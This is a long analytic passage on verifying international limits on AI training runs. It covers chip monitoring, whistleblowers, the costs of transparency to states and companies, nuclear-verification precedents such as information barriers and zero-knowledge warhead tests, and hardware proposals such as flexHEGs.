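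Progress has been slow. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, and then fit it to existing chips. David (in Somerville) (2026) found in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey posted on the forum LessWrong, that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. He says he is no expert, but Shih and colleagues also write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Methods that would let monitoring processors confirm compliance without exposing a company's secrets are even less mature.

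### People who know

Large training runs need engineers, technicians, managers and suppliers, any of whom may disclose a violation. Interviews can reveal inconsistencies between their accounts. A whistleblower channel lets staff report a violation to an international body without going public. Employees may also know about a site that isn't on any list, which a device on a chip would not reveal, so interviews and whistleblower channels can help check whether the list of sites is complete.

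Whether insiders expose a forbidden training run depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. These are high estimates because they assume that each person decides independently. In a country that punishes informers' families, the same fear may silence all 200. Fewer people may also need to know if AI systems take over more of the engineering.

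Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes simple, ready to use and well precedented, but call their effectiveness unclear. Scher and Thiergart are more confident and expect both to work for a wide range of claims. Weapons control cases give some support to each view. A. Q. Khan's suppliers helped correct Libya's account, but thousands of people worked on Iraq's weapons before 1991, and most of what they knew came out only after a war and a defection. A lack of whistleblower reports is weak evidence of compliance unless outsiders have some reason to think that people would dare to make them.

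### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues hope to make up for the weakness of each method by using several. They count six "layers": the three kinds of device, whistleblowers, interviews, and each country's own intelligence services. They believe a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a violator would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three.

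It is easier to believe that checks fail independently at known data centers than at hidden ones. Three devices on the same rack may well fail for different reasons, but none of them will detect a data center that inspectors don't know about. For hidden sites, outsiders would rely mainly on counts of chips leaving the factory, intelligence, and people willing to talk. Only the chip count can be used to estimate how many chips might be missing, and it is reliable only for chips made after the counting starts.

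How much of this could work today depends on what the agreement forbids. The LessWrong survey suggests that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the newer tools would let the data centers switch back on. This seems right, since an inspector with a power meter can tell whether a data center is off, and Epoch AI could see from space that the fans at Horinger were turning. In a general shutdown, the turning fans would be reason enough to ask for an explanation. Under a cap on training, they would show only that Huawei was using its chips, which the agreement would allow.

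## What would that openness cost a state and its companies?

Chip counts, power readings and inspections would help a compliant state show that it is keeping to a cap on AI training. But companies own most of the data centers, so they would bear much of the loss while the government gained credibility. Suppose a government values being believed at 10, and each of its ten AI companies would lose 0.8 by admitting inspectors. The country would gain 2 overall (10 minus 8), but every company would lose, so none will admit them unless the government orders it to or pays it.

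A single refusal can also spoil the result for everyone else. In the earlier example, ten equal data centers together had to account for more than 98% of their chip-hours. If the owner of one refuses to open it, 10% remain unexplained, and foreign governments can't easily tell whether the owner is protecting its business or hiding the state's secret training run.

The costs fall on different parties and come from different kinds of openness:

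| Cost | Who bears most of it | What causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Money and lost computing time | the company | monitoring devices, recomputing part of a run |
| Trade secrets in training methods | the company | access to code and staff |
| Theft of a finished model | the company and the state | handing over copies of the model |
| Exposure of customers' data | customers, then the company | devices that read traffic between chips |
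| Exposure of military or intelligence work | the state | any close monitoring of shared machines |
| Site details useful to an attacker | both | visits, building plans |
| Exposure of weakness or smuggled chips | the state, and whoever bought the chips | inventories with serial numbers |

Baker and colleagues warn in their summary that verification without proper restraint could compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They do not quantify these harms there, and doing so would be much harder than quantifying lost computing time.

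### Lost computing time

Suppose monitoring slows a cluster of 100,000 chips by 1%, and an hour on one chip is worth $2. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the loss is

100,000 × 8,760 × 0.01 × $2 ≈ $17.5 million.

The 1% is an assumption, and $2 was too low a price for October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an hour on an Nvidia H100 then averaged $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. These prices raise the loss to $24 million or $31 million. The transaction price is the better guide because customers actually paid it, but it may already be out of date. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply by late November, and an owner with idle chips loses very little when monitoring slows them down.

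At $2.74 an hour per chip, the cluster's time is worth $2.4 billion a year, so a 1% slowdown would cost $24 million a year. That is unlikely to decide whether a state opens up. Recomputing 2% of the earlier 90-day training run would cost about $12 million more. New hardware could cost far more. Baker and colleagues say that owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough to monitor themselves. If each replacement cost $25,000, refitting this cluster would cost $2.5 billion, about 100 times the yearly cost of the slowdown.

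These sums leave out what the company loses by obeying the cap, because it would lose that even if nobody checked.

### Methods, models and customers' data

Inspectors who read a company's code may learn how to train models more cheaply. If a rival copied a technique that cut the computation by 10%, it would save about $59 million on a run like the one in the example, and would save again on every later run. The company that invented the technique would lose some of its lead, though it wouldn't lose that money directly.

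A thief could also take the finished model. Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without repeating the training. A trillion weights fit on a portable drive. At October prices, the 90-day run that produced them would cost about $590 million. If inspections raised the chance of theft by one percentage point, the expected loss would be about $6 million in computing time, which is less than the cost of the slowdown.

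The damage from theft is greater than that figure, because the thief also gains years of research and the model's capabilities. For the state, theft could defeat the purpose of the agreement, since a rival that obeyed the cap could still run a stolen model that the cap would have stopped it from training. Inspectors need to handle the weights if they recompute part of a run, but not if they only count chips.

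Data centers that serve customers also hold those customers' secrets. A device that reads the traffic between chips could pick up a hospital's patient records or a law firm's drafts. A leak would hurt the customers first, and then the company if they took their business elsewhere. Losing 2% of its business would cost an owner of 100,000 fully rented chips $48 million a year, twice as much as the slowdown. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. But a large provider may serve millions of small customers from one big cluster, and a device on that cluster could expose all of them.

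### Military work and targets

If an intelligence agency rents chips in a commercial data center, inspectors could learn something about its work without seeing a secret document. For example, a power meter might show when the agency was unusually busy. The company may not know enough about the work to judge the risk, so the government would have to decide which buildings it could safely open to inspectors.

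Visits also produce information an attacker could use. Satellite photographs already show where the largest sites are and how much cooling they have, so declaring their addresses gives away little. The layout of a site's power supply and which pumps it can't run without are more sensitive. Iran cited attacks on its nuclear sites as a reason for keeping inspectors out, and a government that feared war might give a similar reason for refusing visits to its data centers.

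Monitoring equipment is more dangerous still if it can shut chips down, because a foreign government that gained control of it could disable the cluster without a physical attack. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution about devices that enforce rules as well as check compliance, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why the transparency–security trade-off that Vaynman had described earlier with Coe is worse for some weapons than for others.

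The first question is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. A battleship doesn't look like a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a civilian one. If the uses look alike, a violator can pass off military uses as civilian, and other states need better intelligence or closer inspections.

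How much a state and its companies risk by admitting inspectors depends partly on how widely, and for how many purposes, the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors who check one type of drone may learn the weaknesses of others, or see unrelated equipment stored nearby. Even in a civilian drone factory, they could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, and where to bomb to prevent it. They could also learn commercial secrets, such as the design of a better power system. Nuclear weapons programmes are more isolated, so inspecting one reveals less about the rest of the armed forces.

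The two questions produce four combinations:

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Few obstacles: long-range rockets from 1970, early satellites | Inspectors may see too much: aircraft, warships |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | States need close inspections but can tolerate them: nuclear technology | The "dead zone", where states need close inspections but can't afford them: drones, cyber weapons |

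Vaynman and Volpe scored 24 weapons technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. The pattern is striking, but they assigned the scores themselves, and only two technologies fell into the easiest group. They don't claim that technology alone determines whether states reach agreements. States may have other reasons to reject limits on drones, such as how useful drones are in war.

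A technology can move from one group to another. Vaynman and Volpe think the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed largely because civilian and military rockets were still hard to tell apart. By the 1970s they were easy to tell apart, because the superpowers launched civilian rockets from open pads and kept their military missiles in underground silos. Civilian and military space technology became harder to tell apart as satellites took on more jobs.

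### Where AI falls

By these criteria, AI in general belongs in the dead zone. The same chips can train a model for a bank or an air force, and switching between the two uses may only require loading different software. Both the armed forces and civilian businesses can use AI for many tasks, so inspectors could see almost any kind of secret.

The historical record offers less evidence about limits on AI chips. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors, along with technologies that only support or improve weapons. They say most of these would have counted as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits them. But they don't count this as support for their theory, because states have had little to gain from limiting such technologies. Governments would have more to gain from limiting AI chips if they came to fear large training runs enough.

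A cap on training would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI because it applies to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors don't have to tell them apart. They only have to tell a large training run from other uses of the chips, which is still hard but is a narrower task. States made a similar choice in the nuclear case by inspecting a limited set of activities closely. Inspectors could still see more than they need to, however, because the same building may hold customers' data, military work and the company's most valuable model.

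### What Anthropic showed and withheld

In November 2026, two American companies revealed which secrets they were willing to give up. Both acted voluntarily rather than under a treaty, and neither was trying to prove it had obeyed a limit on training.

Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to find out how much AI was speeding up its research, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and spent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, or about 140 working days. That is a small amount of work for a large company, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

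The information Anthropic shared was far more sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes METR's list of it, which includes data about training, such as compute figures, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

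METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but it found some hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

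Anthropic let METR see the evidence but not publish it, so it was evidently more worried about competitors than about METR. A treaty inspector from a rival country would be harder to admit, because whatever the inspector learned might reach a competitor. Anthropic's openness with METR is therefore weak evidence that an American company would accept Chinese inspectors, or that a Chinese company would accept American ones.

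The redactions also made the result less persuasive, because readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, much as outsiders had to trust the IAEA's unpublished margin of error in South Africa. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted that they were necessary to get a report at all.

Access also caused Anthropic some embarrassment. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version, which METR also read, but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic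 risks from the July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A government that admits inspectors runs the same risk that they will find its accurate statements misleading.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI published a record of its progress in pretraining, the first and largest-scale stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The record lists each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 0.5 every time, its loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is about 0.51. Researchers also call loss log-perplexity.

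Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), admitted in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing the company's loss figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors learned how fast OpenAI was improving, but the figures alone don't show how. OpenAI therefore gave up less than it would have by publishing its training code.

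The figures are also hard to check, because outsiders don't have the sample of code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the figures leave out the later stages of training, and that companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide up text differently. It still urges Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. In a comment quoted there, Cotra calls perplexity a natural measure to limit in many schemes for slowing AI development. If a treaty limited perplexity, states would have to disclose figures like those OpenAI hesitated to publish, and let inspectors test them.

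Disclosure hurts a company more when its competitors don't disclose too. When OpenAI discloses its progress and its competitors don't, they learn about OpenAI and it learns nothing in return. If they all disclosed, each would give up some secrecy but learn where the others stood. For the same reason, states may be more willing to open up under a mutual agreement than on their own.

### Leading and lagging states

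Even if both states opened up, the leader would lose more than the laggard, because it has more methods and models worth stealing and its rival is well placed to use them. Suppose being believed is worth 10 to each state, but the leader would lose 12 by opening up and the laggard would lose 4. The laggard would end up 6 better off, but the leader would end up 2 worse off, so it would stay closed even if it were compliant. If the laggard also gained 5 from what its inspectors learned, a mutual deal would leave the two states 9 better off in total, but the leader would want a concession worth more than 2 before agreeing.

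The lagging state has fewer secrets worth stealing but may be more afraid of looking weak, as Britain was when it refused to let inspectors see its depleted stocks between the wars. An accurate count of the lagging state's chips could reassure the leading state that its rival is not about to catch up. That might make the leading state more willing to slow down, but it could also persuade it to press its advantage.

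Export controls give the lagging state another reason to stay silent. Suppose it has 500,000 chips, 50,000 of them smuggled, and has kept every training run below the cap. If it declares all the serial numbers, the exporting country may trace the smugglers and cut off the supply. If it declares only 450,000, inspectors who find the rest may suspect a secret training run. Staying closed can therefore look safer, even to a state that has complied with the cap.

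### Which refusals would look suspicious?

These drawbacks are therefore serious enough that some compliant states would refuse checks, but mainly the most intrusive ones. A refusal is weaker evidence of cheating when more compliant states would refuse too. With the same 40% starting estimate that a state is cheating, refusing a simple chip count raises the estimate to about 87% if only 10% of compliant states would also refuse. Refusing to hand over code and weights for recomputation raises it to only about 47% if 75% of compliant states would do the same.

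The 10% is plausible only for states with few smuggled chips. If half of compliant states had enough smuggled chips to refuse a count, a refusal would raise the estimate to about 57%. Blocking a count would then look much less suspicious, provided outsiders knew how common smuggling was.

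## Can a state prove compliance while revealing less?

A compliant state may refuse to hand over its code only to protect it. If inspectors could verify compliance without seeing the code, fewer compliant states would need to refuse. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s, because inspectors who can measure a warhead freely may learn how to build one.

The main solution is the information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement, compares it with a threshold both sides have agreed on, and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. If the threshold is at least 2 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector sees the same green light for a container with 3 kilograms as for one with 5.

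### The Trilateral Initiative

After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than they wanted for weapons. From 1996 to 2002 they worked with the IAEA on the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could monitor the surplus permanently without learning weapon secrets. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) explains that secrecy was partly a legal duty, because the NPT forbids its nuclear-armed members from helping other countries get the bomb.

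Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that when the three parties were deciding how much to verify, they considered confirming that each item was a particular model of warhead, or even following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. They settled for inspecting plutonium in secret forms without trying to establish that it came from warheads. Passing the inspection would therefore show that a government had given up some plutonium, but not that it had dismantled a warhead.

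The equipment checked three things about a closed container: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. A detector identified the plutonium by the energies of its gamma rays, which differ between isotopes. The plutonium counted as weapons-grade if it contained at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. A neutron counter helped measure the mass. The inspector saw a green or red light for each check, and the system shut itself down if anyone opened it.

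By November 2001 the two governments had almost agreed on a model legal text. But the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. In 2002 they declared the project a success and ended it, and neither has submitted any plutonium under it. Mayhew thinks calling it a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon.

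The project's final report was too generous in finding no technical problem that would stop the IAEA from doing the job. Mayhew lists three unsettled matters: the cost, the point at which plutonium counts as unusable for weapons, and how each side could trust the equipment. The cost can hardly have been decisive, since one unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. Trust in the equipment was a more serious problem. By 2010, American and Russian scientists had demonstrated a finished prototype to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, but the IAEA would still have needed to check it for itself. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years of research no information barrier had satisfied both host and inspector.

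### Marbles and warheads

With a fixed limit, the host also knows exactly how much material it can remove without being caught. If 2 kilograms is enough for a green light, the host can take 3 kilograms out of a 5-kilogram item and still pass. Inspectors can avoid this by comparing each warhead with one they already believe is genuine, but an ordinary information barrier would then have to store a detailed measurement of the genuine one.

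*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a test that never measures the secret. It adapted the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An earlier conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston), explained the idea with marbles.

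Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a secret number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If Bob finds 1,037 marbles in both, the bags almost certainly matched, but he can't tell how many of the 1,037 came from a bag. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave it for last.

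With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles:

1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead, for example by choosing one at random from missiles on active duty.
2. The host privately works out how many neutrons get through such a warhead at each point. If a detector would record 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 300 with the warhead there, the host preloads it with 700.
3. The inspectors choose an angle. The host brings two sets of detectors preloaded for that angle, and the inspectors decide which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the warhead under test.
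4. The host exposes both warheads to the neutron beam. If they are the same, every detector ends up at about 1,000.

The inspectors knew beforehand that an honest test would give about 1,000, so they learn nothing about the design from that result. Chance typically moves the count by about 32 either way. If the host had removed some material, so that 400 neutrons got through, the detector would show about 1,100. The extra 100 is more than three times the usual variation.

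A cheating host could preload one set to match a fake, but the inspectors have an even chance of using that set on the genuine warhead, which would make both results wrong. The host's chance of going undetected through five such rounds is one in 32. Slides by Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%. The wrong counts would also reveal something about the warhead. Only a cheating host therefore risks its secrets, which is the kind of difference in cost that Spence's theory requires.

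*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) mentions that a team at Princeton tested the 2014 proposal, which had relied on calculations. The team used aluminium and steel cubes instead of a warhead. Its detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics to tamper with. The test clearly exposed three of four altered arrangements. In the fourth, an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, and the result would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on whether that counts as a failure.

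This version could also miss a swap of one isotope for another, such as reactor-grade plutonium for weapons-grade. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam, so the inspectors can't separate the warhead's effect from the filter's. They tested this with molybdenum and tungsten in place of plutonium, and measurements of about five minutes exposed the wrong mixtures. A box that matched the genuine cylinder from the front failed the test when they turned it.

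The inspectors still received a full spectrum, and it is hard to establish that so much data is harmless. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built a circuit that counts neutrons only in two short time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard errors. The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, all large enough to X-ray or cut open, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal.

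This is progress, though Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. They also note that no state has yet tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state. All the comparison methods need a genuine warhead as the reference, because if the reference is a dummy, identical dummies will pass.

### Who had the box last?

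The host worries that the inspector's device could be used to spy, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it, so each wants to be the last to examine it. In the Trilateral talks, the Americans or Russians would have tested any IAEA equipment by secret methods, and might have rejected it without giving a reason or never returned it.

The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. Britain and Norway later worked similarly, building two prototypes from a jointly agreed design in 2009, one in each country, according to a UK government presentation (2012). Joint design makes it harder to hide a means of cheating in the design, but somebody can still alter a finished copy.

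Random selection helps inspectors catch a host that rigs some of the copies. Suppose the host checks ten identical devices, and the inspectors then pick one at random to use and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it. If it has rigged more than one, the inspectors will find at least one when they dismantle the nine.

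The host can protect itself in the same way. Kowitt and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply n copies and the host take apart all but two. They put the chance of missing a malicious device at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% with ten copies. But that is the chance that two particular copies are both left intact. If one bad device is enough to steal the secret, the chance that it is left intact is 2/n, or 20% with ten copies, and the inspecting side would have to supply 100 copies to reduce it to 2%.

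Sampling can't expose a flaw in the common design, because every copy has it. Kütt and Glaser tried to get around this with an Apple IIe, whose 1970s processor has only about 4,200 transistors. Nobody designing a processor then would have thought to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later. Their machine could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes. Kowitt and colleagues, whose own circuit has no software, object that both sides would still have to check the Apple IIe's.

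In Libya, the IAEA avoided the problem through its choice of inspectors. The two who saw the bomb drawings both came from countries with nuclear weapons, as Kelley explains, so they could learn little that would do harm. This would work less well for AI, because an expert from a rival company might learn a great deal.

### Fingerprints and proofs for training runs

A company can commit to a training record without showing it. It runs the record through a hash function, standard software that turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. During the run, the company gives inspectors a fingerprint of each day's record. If they later ask for day 37, it shows them only that day's record, and they check that it matches the fingerprint.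 The company should add a long random number to each record before hashing it, or outsiders might guess a simple entry, such as a chip count, by trying every possibility.

The fingerprint shows that the company hasn't changed its record, but not that the record was true. It is still useful because a violator has to commit to a false record before knowing which parts the inspectors will recompute. Hash functions take little computation and are widely used, so companies could start now.

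Recomputing still exposes some code and data. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial remedy, a sealed mode on Nvidia's chips that could run only software both sides have approved and hide the data from both. In 2024 they doubted that existing chips were secure enough to resist a powerful government.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for recomputing. The company would prove mathematically that the run behind its fingerprints followed the rules of training and used less than, say, 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors would check the proof on their own computers without seeing the model, the data or the code. They would have to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the company's machines. Researchers had produced such proofs for small models by 2024, but making a proof took far more computation than the training. If it took a thousand times as much, proving the 90-day run in the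 earlier example would occupy the same 100,000 chips for nearly 250 years.

### Hardware that reports only compliance

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone breaks in. The second processor, which unlike an inspector would always be present, could compare the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared and report only whether the two match.

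Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states could come to trust such a device. They could review an existing design, but subtle weaknesses are hard to find, and people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted such weaknesses in two encryption standards. They could design a new device together and justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same answer. If this raised the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chips' price, 100,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost an extra $125 million. Either side might also be able to stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a different answer.

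Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc build the protective cases for the other's chips, since the bloc building the cases would want them to be hard to open. They would not have each bloc build the other's processors, because a hidden flaw could let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

One proposal is to test one finished device in every thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 tampered devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would be over 99% with 5,000 tampered devices, but only 0.1% with one. A secret training run needs thousands of chips, but a thief might be able to steal a model through a single tampered chip. Random testing is therefore much better at detecting violations of the cap than at protecting the company's secrets.

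The hardware was still not ready in 2026, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until there is substantial progress.

### Keeping the secrets in another building

A simpler approach is to move the secret work elsewhere. The Trilateral Initiative planned something similar for the plants that would turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Inspectors would have checked everything that entered or left the plants, but gone inside only once a year.

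A government could similarly put its military and intelligence computing in separate data centers, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and let them measure only the electricity going into the military ones. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Huawei's site at Horinger, a 15-megawatt supply can run about 10,000 chips, or 88 million chip-hours a year. With the chips in the earlier example, a run at the cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs at least 139 million chip-hours. The site would therefore need 19 months to reach the cap, even if it did nothing else and wasted no time. Inspectors could rule out a violation there in any shorter period without knowing what the chips were doing.

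Two such sites working together could reach the cap in under ten months, so the limit has to cover all the exempt sites at once. Governments would also have to lower it as chips became more efficient. Separation costs money, especially if agencies now rent space in commercial data centers, and foreigners can learn from it which buildings to attack. But it needs no new technology, and American intelligence agencies already use some separate data centers.

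| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | What the inspector must trust | State of development by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of records | The company hasn't changed its record | Every part it doesn't have to show | The original record, unless someone recomputes it | In everyday use for other purposes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a run | The declared run met the rule | Model, data and code | The mathematics and the checking software | Small models only |
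| FlexHEG | The chip did only permitted work | The details of the work | The design, the factory and the case | Not ready to deploy |
| Separate sites | The most computing a closed site could do | All the work inside it | The power meter and the list of sites | Possible now |

### Is a cheap proof a weak one?

If these methods lower the cost of opening, they lower it for violators too, but in the earlier model the risk of exposure is what deters violators. Lowering the cost from 3 to 0.5 raises the chance of detection needed to deter them only from 23% to 32%. Inspectors with a 50% chance of detecting a violation would therefore still deter violators, and a compliant state would gain 9.5 by opening instead of 7.

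When proving compliance reveals less, compliant states that previously had too much to lose by opening up can do so. Fewer compliant states then refuse, so a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a violation, as in the earlier example of 60 compliant states.

The objection is stronger if hiding the details also makes violations harder to detect. Suppose the new method lowers the cost from 3 to 0.5 and the chance of detection from 50% to 25%. A violator would then gain 2 on average by opening, so it would open too. The 2-kilogram limit on plutonium has this weakness, while the comparison with a genuine warhead largely avoids it.

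False alarms are also harder to clear up when nobody is allowed to see the evidence. South Africa could explain the stray uranium at its explosives site by showing inspectors where it came from. A host whose device shows a red light may be unable to explain why without revealing the secret. Faults do happen. For example, the neutron source that Kowitt and colleagues used varied by more than 15% in a single day. An agreement would need rules for repeating a failed test before anyone treats it as a violation.

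### Chips that no device watches

All these methods test only what the state presents, so, like other checks on declared sites, they can miss hidden plutonium and training runs. A hidden run could use chips made before the new processors existed, or chips from a secret factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose keeping a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, and having intelligence agencies look for violations. They accept that small amounts of computing would probably remain outside the system.

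A violator will choose the site where it is least likely to be detected. Suppose a device would detect a forbidden run at a declared data center 95% of the time, but outsiders have only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data center. The violator will use the hidden site and open all its declared sites, gaining 6.5 on average. Improving the device from 95% to 99% would not change that. The violator would keep its declared sites closed only if outsiders had more than a 32% chance of finding the hidden one, so extra money is probably better spent on tracking chips from the factory than on improving the device.
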